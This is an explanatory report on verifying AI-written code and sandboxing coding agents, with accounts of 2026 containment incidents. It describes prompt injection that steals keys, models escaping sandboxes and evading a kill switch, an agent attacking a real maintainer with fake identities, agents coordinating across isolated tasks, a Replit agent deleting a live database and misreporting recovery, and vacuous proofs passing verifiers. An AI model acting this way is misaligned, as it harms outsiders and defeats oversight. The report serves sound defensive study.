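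These were small programs of 221 to 618 lines, in a restricted form of Java that Forge can translate. Nobody has proved that the extracted model means the same as the Java. Forge also derives its contracts from the code, so if Claude misread a required safety distance, the contract could contain the same wrong number. An early version generated some contracts that consisted only of the word "true", which the verifiers passed because there was nothing to prove. The researchers then added an audit to catch empty contracts.

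### Verified, but vacuous

Vempaty and colleagues identify three "surfaces" where verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof, the proof may have no connection to the intended specification, or the specification may not capture what the user wanted.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. Without a postcondition, Dafny can still prove that the program terminates and never reads past the end of the list, but it proves nothing about the answer. If the postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even though the correct answer for the list [5, 3, 7] is 7.

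The researchers reproduced an earlier system to see how often the connection was missing. In that system, a model writes Dafny code, which the system then translates into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 small problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a postcondition that referred to a rule in the separate specification.

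The 1.9% figure overstates the problem because the check only looks for a reference by name, so it rejects a good postcondition that spells out the rule instead. A better measure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. The example in the earlier system's prompt had none either, so Claude was probably copying the example rather than gaming the check. Most of the programs were also right, but the evidence for that comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from the proofs.

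Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications seem the most likely cause, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible.

They then checked the specifications more directly, partly by turning each postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepted known right answers and rejected known wrong ones. Of the 1,316 solutions that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 40.7% had a specification that passed these checks. This casts doubt on the idea that people can safely read only the specification, because the models often got the specification wrong even when their code was right.

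Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, found a smaller problem of the same kind. Their system, which also revises its work after failed proofs, produced 298 proved C programs. They rejected 51 because the specification was too weak, contradicted the request or was unclear. Their standard was lenient, since a specification could pass by covering just one branch of the request.

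A proof can also depend on something nobody has proved. In Verus, an "assume" statement makes the verifier accept a fact without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements, and functions marked as trusted, can hide a weakened specification while Verus still reports success. This is fairly easy to detect. Breen and colleagues' system searches for these shortcuts and rejects any draft that drops part of the original specification.

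Weak specifications are harder to catch automatically, but Hickey proposes several checks. One requires a proof that at least one input satisfies the preconditions, because if they contradict each other, any program meets the specification. Another introduces faults into the code and confirms that the proof fails. If the proof for a sorting program still works when the program is changed to return an empty list, the specification needs another clause. In a third check, a separate agent writes examples from the original request, and the specification has to imply them. Tests therefore remain useful, but now for checking the specification.

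People may need this help even with short specifications. Vero manually reviewed each of its specifications, yet several errors got through. It found them by letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor, the operating system and any unverified libraries behave as described. Like a mock in a test, an assumption about a library may not match the library's real behavior. In Weber's exam-grading system, a proof based on the same wrong assumption about browsers as the mock would also have missed the broken document preview. Hickey suggests keeping the code that interacts with hardware and the operating system in a small layer that people review, with monitors that detect broken assumptions while the program runs.

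Verified programs can also be too slow to use. Breen and colleagues' system verified 127 solutions to easy and medium competition problems, but only 38 passed the original tests. Of the rest, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. The specifications set no speed requirements, so agents could choose slow methods that were easier to verify, and Dafny's translation into Python slowed the programs further.

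None of the 127 gave a wrong answer, which is encouraging, but a program that runs out of time may stop before it produces one. The specifications in this test came from the benchmark's creators, not from the agent that wrote the code. The creators had corrected 14 of the 250 specifications after a review.

Some requirements are too vague to express in formal logic. Weber's students needed an explanation of their grades that they could understand. A specification can require one sentence for each grading criterion, but no formula captures whether a disappointed student will understand the explanation, so somebody has to show it to students and ask them.

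### Fermat's Last Theorem

Agents can do much more when the goal is precise and the checker is strong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, from September 2026, describes how dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean in 11 days.

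The Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

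Nobody needs to read 13 million lines to trust the result. Lean accepted the proof, and two independent programs checked it, one of which confirmed that the final statement matched Mathlib's. That statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof couldn't have made the theorem false, though it could have wasted the agents' time.

People do need to know exactly what they are trusting, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed with a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted. The security company had found an operation on text that gave an empty result by Lean's logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. Treating both results as true produces a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The bogus proof used an option that trusts the compiler as well as the kernel, so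 the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean lists trust in the compiler as an extra axiom, or unproved assumption, whereas Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

Machine-checked proofs suit mathematics better than they suit most software. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's theorem means, whereas the requirements for a program can change from month to month. Software may also have to run quickly, handle network faults and satisfy its users, none of which applies to a proof of the theorem.

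For some software, proofs come close to replacing tests and review. Hickey would first use them for cryptography, access rules and programs that read fixed message formats, and would leave large, tangled systems in their existing languages. Proofs can also work for parts of ordinary products. A team probably can't prove that its export button is what users need, but it could try to prove that the exported file never contains a row that the user isn't allowed to see.

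## How does a sandbox for a coding agent work?

When an agent checks its own work, it runs code that nobody has read. A sandbox limits the harm this code can do, and the restrictions it needs depend on what could go wrong.

### Accidents, attacks and bad packages

Agents can do harm without anyone attacking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a Claude agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check blocked both actions.

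An attacker can also hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in the code. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and may not tell them apart. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page that looked like a programming guide contained instructions, in tiny print, to collect the user's access keys and send them to a website. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the file that held the keys, so the Gemini model printed the file with a shell command.

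Stolen keys are especially damaging because a thief can use them from anywhere, long after the agent has stopped. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, along with an instruction to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Teaching a model to distrust web pages doesn't help here, because the request came from the user.

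Most programs also depend on packages, which are ready-made code from public collections. Installing a package can run its author's code immediately. Prasakis (2026) adds in *SideKernel* that models sometimes invent package names, which can lead an agent to install malware.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that prompt injection can lead to stolen data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, follow them to find private data, and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the theft fails, no matter how susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

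A coding agent usually works on private code, reads packages and web pages, and can send data out over the internet. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. He is critical of defences that only make an attack less likely to work, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

The trifecta covers data theft but not damage to files. An agent with no internet access can still delete a project, so a sandbox has to restrict access to files as well as the network. The two restrictions also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with the sandbox to regain network access.

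### Four kinds of isolation

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

The lightest method lets the agent's code send requests, called system calls, directly to the kernel of the host, the computer that the sandbox runs on, but configures that kernel to refuse certain requests. Claude Code does this with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and its commands can write only inside the project folder. A permitted system call may still reach a bug in the host's kernel, and according to gVisor's documentation, a general-purpose set of rules has to permit most system calls.

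A container adds its own files and libraries, so a program inside it seems to have a computer to itself. But containers share the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that answers the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

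A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. Amazon built one of the best known, Firecracker, to run many customers' code on the same computers. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that cloud companies had traditionally chosen between secure but heavy virtual machines and light but less secure containers. An attacker inside a microVM has to get through the small program that manages it before reaching the host.

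Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for all four.

| Isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host | Start-up time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process (bubblewrap) | The kernel | 30 ms | Someone has to write careful rules |
| Container (Docker, without administrator rights) | The kernel | 300 ms | Someone has to build and update its files |
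| User-space kernel (gVisor) | No kernel directly, but gVisor makes some requests to it | 200 ms | Some programs run more slowly or behave differently |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and the program that manages the microVM | 100 ms | Each one needs its own kernel and memory |

Wang and Zheng built a competing tool, Sandlock, which restricts processes and starts in about 6 ms. Their figure for Firecracker is still consistent with the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which says Firecracker starts in under 125 ms and adds less than 5 MiB of memory per microVM. Stronger isolation therefore doesn't have to mean a slower start. The differences matter most if every command gets a new sandbox, because the agent then waits at every command instead of once per session. At 40 commands a minute, it would spend 12 seconds of each minute waiting for Docker, or 4 seconds waiting for Firecracker.

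Price can matter more than speed. The Chinese company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that microVMs have to run directly on physical servers, whereas gVisor also runs inside ordinary virtual machines, which makes it much cheaper. But gVisor is a rewrite of Linux and can get details wrong. One common terminal program used 97% of a processor core under gVisor but almost none under real Linux.

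The right sandbox also depends on who is using the agent. Even Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs where hostile customers may share a computer. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers. It uses process restrictions for Claude Code, whose users can usually read a shell command, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its product for office workers, most of whom can't read one.

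### Destinations, keys and undoing mistakes

An agent that can't escape its virtual machine could still leak every file inside if it has open internet access. Most sandboxes therefore send traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed ones.

Choosing which sites to allow is difficult because attackers can use an allowed site to steal data. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can create an address that collects data, and the attack with tiny print used it. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now treats allowing a site as permission to do anything the site offers. It fixed this vulnerability with a second proxy, which passes a request to Anthropic only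 if the request carries the session's own access token.

A proxy can also apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a site but refusing uploads. But most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it first. Wang and Zheng explain that programs in the sandbox must then trust the sandbox's own certificate, and they make this optional.

Keys are safest outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder. When the agent contacts an approved server, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key and removes the key from any reply. This prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the key by sending requests through the proxy. The proxy for the web version of Claude Code therefore also checks what the agent is sending, for example that it is changing only its assigned branch.

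Credentials should also give an agent as little access as possible. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee gives each agent a token for a single code repository, and a separate signing key so that anyone can see which changes came from an agent. Willison suggests that any cloud credentials an agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

When something goes wrong, a team can use a snapshot to return the sandbox to an earlier state. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* describes Sprites, a service that saves the whole environment, including installed packages and settings that Git doesn't track. Sandlock can keep an agent's file changes separate until somebody accepts or discards them.

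Neither tool can recall the fifty emails that an agent sent to Boonstra's colleagues. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing requests until someone has accepted the work. That would work for an email, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

Teams also have to decide how long to keep a sandbox. Reusing one across sessions saves set-up time, but Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in an agent's notes or project files will load every time the agent starts.

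### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose an agent repairing the broken export button installs a package for writing spreadsheets. The package is malicious, and its installation script searches for keys and source code to send to an attacker.

A person or an automatic check may have to approve the command first. Installing a package is routine, so the command will probably go ahead.

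The command then starts inside the sandbox, where it can access the project folder but not the developer's other files, and has no direct internet connection. On Linux, Claude Code uses a small relay program to pass traffic to the proxy, according to Anthropic's documentation. The package collection is on the proxy's list, so the download succeeds. The proxy checks only where the package comes from, so it can't detect that the package is malicious.

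Next, the installation script runs. It searches for keys and finds at most a placeholder. It tries to send the source code to the attacker's server, but the proxy blocks the request. If the package registry accepts uploads and the proxy allows them, however, the script could publish the stolen code there under the attacker's account.

The script could also break out by exploiting a bug in the kernel. If the sandbox is a container or a restricted process, one serious bug in the host's kernel could be enough. With gVisor or a microVM, the script would need to get through another layer first.

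Installing the package requires the internet, but running the tests usually shouldn't. Sandlock can cut off the network when the test program starts. The tests then run against a database inside the sandbox, so a test that deletes every customer record does no lasting harm.

The script can also edit the project's own files, perhaps so that the export button lets the wrong people download data. The sandbox has to allow this, because changing those files is the agent's job. A snapshot can undo the edit, but only if the tests or reviewers catch it. Good isolation protects the developer's computer, but it doesn't ensure that the code is safe to merge.

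### Why not ask a person each time?

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and the figure was 97% in a later count. Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment.

In one study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

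The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people stop reading routine requests. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

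The sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, because most commands inside it no longer needed approval. But a developer running 20 agents that would each have made 100 requests still sees 320. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* calls human oversight "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Code review has a similar problem, but permission decisions are smaller and the agent has to wait for each one.

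In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each action, the default. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. An outside company tested the three Claude models in auto mode with 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. However, the company had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better.

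Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also imagines a package with instructions to download files before running the tests, using a second package that steals data. Many legitimate projects have similar instructions, and he can't see how a classifier would distinguish them from the malicious ones. Anthropic itself describes auto mode as a layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

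### A place where the program works

A sandbox with no files or network connection would be the safest, but an agent couldn't build anything in it. *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls sandboxing "a sensible default" but warns that teams need much more than isolation. An agent needs all the tools to build and test the program, a secure way to log in to other services, and enough memory and processing power.

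Prasakis surveyed 33 current and former sandbox users. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that existing sandboxes made many realistic tests impossible. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a sandbox might run Python code securely but block the agent from the internet or the file system. AISI built a toolkit that lets testers set tool access, host protection and network access separately. A simple test can run in a few linked containers, a larger one can imitate a more complex system, and a high-risk one can use full virtual machines.

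In AISI's design, the program that runs the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Husain (2026), in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments*, recommends the same separation for reliability. A tool that runs out of memory while loading a large file shouldn't crash an agent that has been working for hours. Anthropic learned the value of this separation with Cowork, which at first ran entirely inside its virtual machine and became unusable whenever the machine failed to start.

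Many teams first try to run agents on their continuous integration servers, which test each proposed change automatically. Husain considers these servers a poor fit because they start slowly and soon shut down, while an agent may work for days and change its environment. The finance company Ramp instead prepares a machine image every 30 minutes with everything already installed. A new agent takes a ready machine, fetches the latest code and begins work in under a second.

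Husain's note is based on a talk by Adam Azzam, who works at Modal, a company that sells sandboxes, but researchers have found similar delays. *Readie* (2026) attributes slow starts to loading the packages and data that a program needs, and *NitroBox* reports that creating, running and resetting containers takes up a significant part of agents' training time. If the packages take a minute to load, saving 100 ms on isolation barely shortens the wait.

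Databases make sandboxing harder because each agent needs its own copy. If two agents share a test database, one may delete a customer record that the other's test depends on. If a clean copy takes five minutes to load, a developer who needs one a day will hardly notice, but an agent that needs one before each of ten test runs an hour will spend 50 minutes of that hour waiting.

The copy also needs realistic substitutes for customer records and outside services. Real records would put private data back within the agent's reach, but a database with three invented customers is too small to test whether the export button can handle a million rows. Unrealistic stand-ins for outside services will hide faults, as the mocks in Weber's exam-grading system did, and somebody has to update each stand-in when the real service changes.

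Finally, a test should give the same result each time unless the code has changed. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases from coding datasets both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. About 13% failed even in the ordinary containers, mostly because of unreliable tests, incomplete environments or faulty datasets. An agent that meets such a failure may waste time on it or change code that was correct.

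gVisor at first had a pass rate 1.6 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary containers, and the engineers closed the gap by fixing its faults. AI agents did much of the diagnosis by comparing logs and source code from thousands of cases. Agents can therefore take over some of the work of building their own environments, which may keep it from becoming a lasting bottleneck.

The evidence that environments limit output is weaker than the evidence about code review. Husain, Thoughtworks and Anthropic describe problems they have seen, but none measures how much finished software a company loses to slow or unrealistic environments.

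### Did 2026 solve sandboxing?

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted in January that sandboxing would be solved within the year. He wanted to stop running other people's code on his own devices outside a sandbox. He thought the technology already existed, especially containers and WebAssembly, which runs code in its own restricted environment. He said it still needed design work to make it easy to use.

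Many sandboxes are available. Prasakis compared 21 with his own, and Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build have built-in ones. But of the 68 users of coding agents in his survey, published in October, only 38% were using a sandbox and 51% had never used one. Among those not using one, 60% had never considered it. The percentages are rough because Prasakis recruited people informally, partly through his own contacts. A third of the respondents worked in security, which suggests that use is even lower among ordinary developers.

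Sandboxes are still awkward to set up. Before Lee's agents could start work in August, he had to create a signing key, write a script to keep it separate from his own keys, issue an access token, copy the repository once for each agent and configure every sandbox. After that, an agent made a change and opened a pull request in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

Willison's prediction looks wrong with less than a month of the year left, although he was right about what was missing. In August, he was still looking for a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could cause harm.

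## How well do sandboxes hold?

A sandbox can fail because someone misconfigured it and left open something they meant to close. It can also fail because someone deliberately gave the agent access and misjudged what the agent would do with it, or because the agent got past a barrier that its operators thought was sound. All three kinds of failure happened in 2026.

Most of the public cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which the agent's task is to break into something and the testers usually switch off the filters that normally block attacks. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent misbehaves, but they are better evidence of what happens when a capable, persistent agent reaches a boundary it isn't supposed to cross.

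### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to tighten its sandboxes, network access and permissions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the incident, which involved the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that the company's next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework.

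About a month later, on 20 September, another model escaped. This internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October, to fix its containment. This is the clearest public case of isolation problems delaying work.

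OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company moved this work offline and had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from one another. Virtual machines are among the strongest common isolation layers, and few companies can spend as much on them as OpenAI. OpenAI found these holes itself, which is reassuring, but a stronger model may find holes that these models weren't good enough to exploit.

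Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, frontier training has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is short compared with an attack that takes hours, but a stolen key can be sent out in much less time. The 35 seconds also begin only after someone or something has noticed the problem.

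### An attack that needed no escape

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

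The sandbox itself held. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. They had no need to, because AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools and so it could measure what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code in an ordinary human review, a check that some companies are cutting back. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

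One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had created. AISI was assessing each agent separately, but open internet access gave them a way to interact.

The task made this behaviour more likely. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its permitted scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with the right instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

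The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Since noticing the problem took up to three days, stopping the runs faster would have made little difference.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access. It is also building finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks to ensure that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

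### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 kept describing the maintainer as part of the simulation, which could suggest that the attack was just a misunderstanding. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the situation at AISI without a real internet connection.

An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding as many as 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. A simulator then produced realistic responses to the agent's actions.

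After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the instruction helped but was not a reliable barrier.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although many human programmers now use such files. The researchers listed 15 types of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

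They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider instead of its assigned target.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
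| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might deliver some where attacking is easier. Opus 5's 1% rate is arguably more reassuring, since the model usually stopped because the attack was wrong or outside its task.

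Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

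### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic has described four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Each prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public collection. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran parts of the session, it usually continued.

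Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, based on Claude's statements that its targets were simulated. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated. The attacks required both the faulty configuration and models that would carry them out.

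Anthropic tested whether other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. The cyber filters in one of its public models would have blocked all three, and the auto mode in Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. AI code reviewers make a similar mistake when they rely on a misleading description of a pull request.

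### A deleted database

Ordinary companies rarely ask agents to hack anything, and their accidents tend to be simpler. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, said a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

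The agent already had permission to change the live database, so it didn't have to get past a barrier. The only safeguard was an instruction not to change it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a separate database would have protected Lemkin's records however the agent behaved.

### Which failure is commonest?

| Case | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Faulty configuration |
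| AISI's July 2026 test | Access granted on purpose |
| Replit's deleted database | Access granted on purpose |
| The fifty emails to Boonstra's colleagues | Access granted on purpose |
| OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face | Defeated barrier |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026 | Defeated barrier |

Faulty configuration is the most common cause in these public cases, accounting for four of the nine incidents. But its lead is uncertain, because one partner built all four of Anthropic's tests and may have repeated a single mistake. If we count individual runs instead of incidents, the access that AISI deliberately granted led to 10 bad runs, compared with 7 in Anthropic's incidents.

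The categories also overlap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own accidental internet connections from AISI's deliberate one, and that distinction is fairly easy to draw. OpenAI's September escape is harder to classify, since the gap in the filter was a configuration mistake but led to an escape only because a model found it. It seems clearer that in seven of the nine incidents, somebody had left the way open, by mistake or on purpose.

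These counts depend heavily on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. iTnews reports that AISI checked around 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. Few ordinary companies keep such records or could afford to search them.

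How a company searches also affects what it finds. Anthropic's larger scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was better suited to finding agents that got online than agents that destroyed something locally. An agent that defeats a barrier may also get past the monitoring, and then nobody reports it.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they find. Regulators and researchers press AI developers to disclose incidents, but a small firm whose own agent deletes a database may gain nothing by disclosing it. Many software developers also run coding agents without a sandbox. The most common incidents overall may therefore be accidents involving access that someone granted on purpose, even though faulty configuration is the most common cause among publicly reported incidents.

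### Realism makes failures costlier

AISI could have prevented the July attack by cutting off internet access, but its test would have measured less of what a real attacker can do. Giving an agent more access generally makes tests and work more realistic, but it also lets a failure do more damage. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, but it also can't discover that some old records make the export button crash.

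Replacing the real world with a simulation reduces the danger but can change how the agent behaves. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. Hiding the set-up from an agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred one operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures.

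The opposite mistake, taking real work for a simulation, is more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work, that models believed they were in a simulation. A model that has met many convincing simulations might be quicker to dismiss a real person as part of another simulation. This is only a possibility, since Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

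Teams have options besides full internet access and none at all. AISI is building finer network controls, and OpenAI is building what it calls an "offline world" for training. Both take much more work than turning the internet on or off, because somebody has to decide what each task needs.

They also have to revisit those decisions. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

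### Safe because agents are weak?

The limits of current models may have prevented more harm than safeguards have. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

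METR was judging the risk of catastrophe, so its conclusion is little evidence about the risk of a stolen key or a deleted database. But it is consistent with the results of the simulated challenges, in which practical obstacles were the main reason Mythos 5 gave for not completing an attack. More capable models will overcome some of those obstacles, so a sandbox that was adequate for last year's agent may not be adequate for the next one, even with the same settings.

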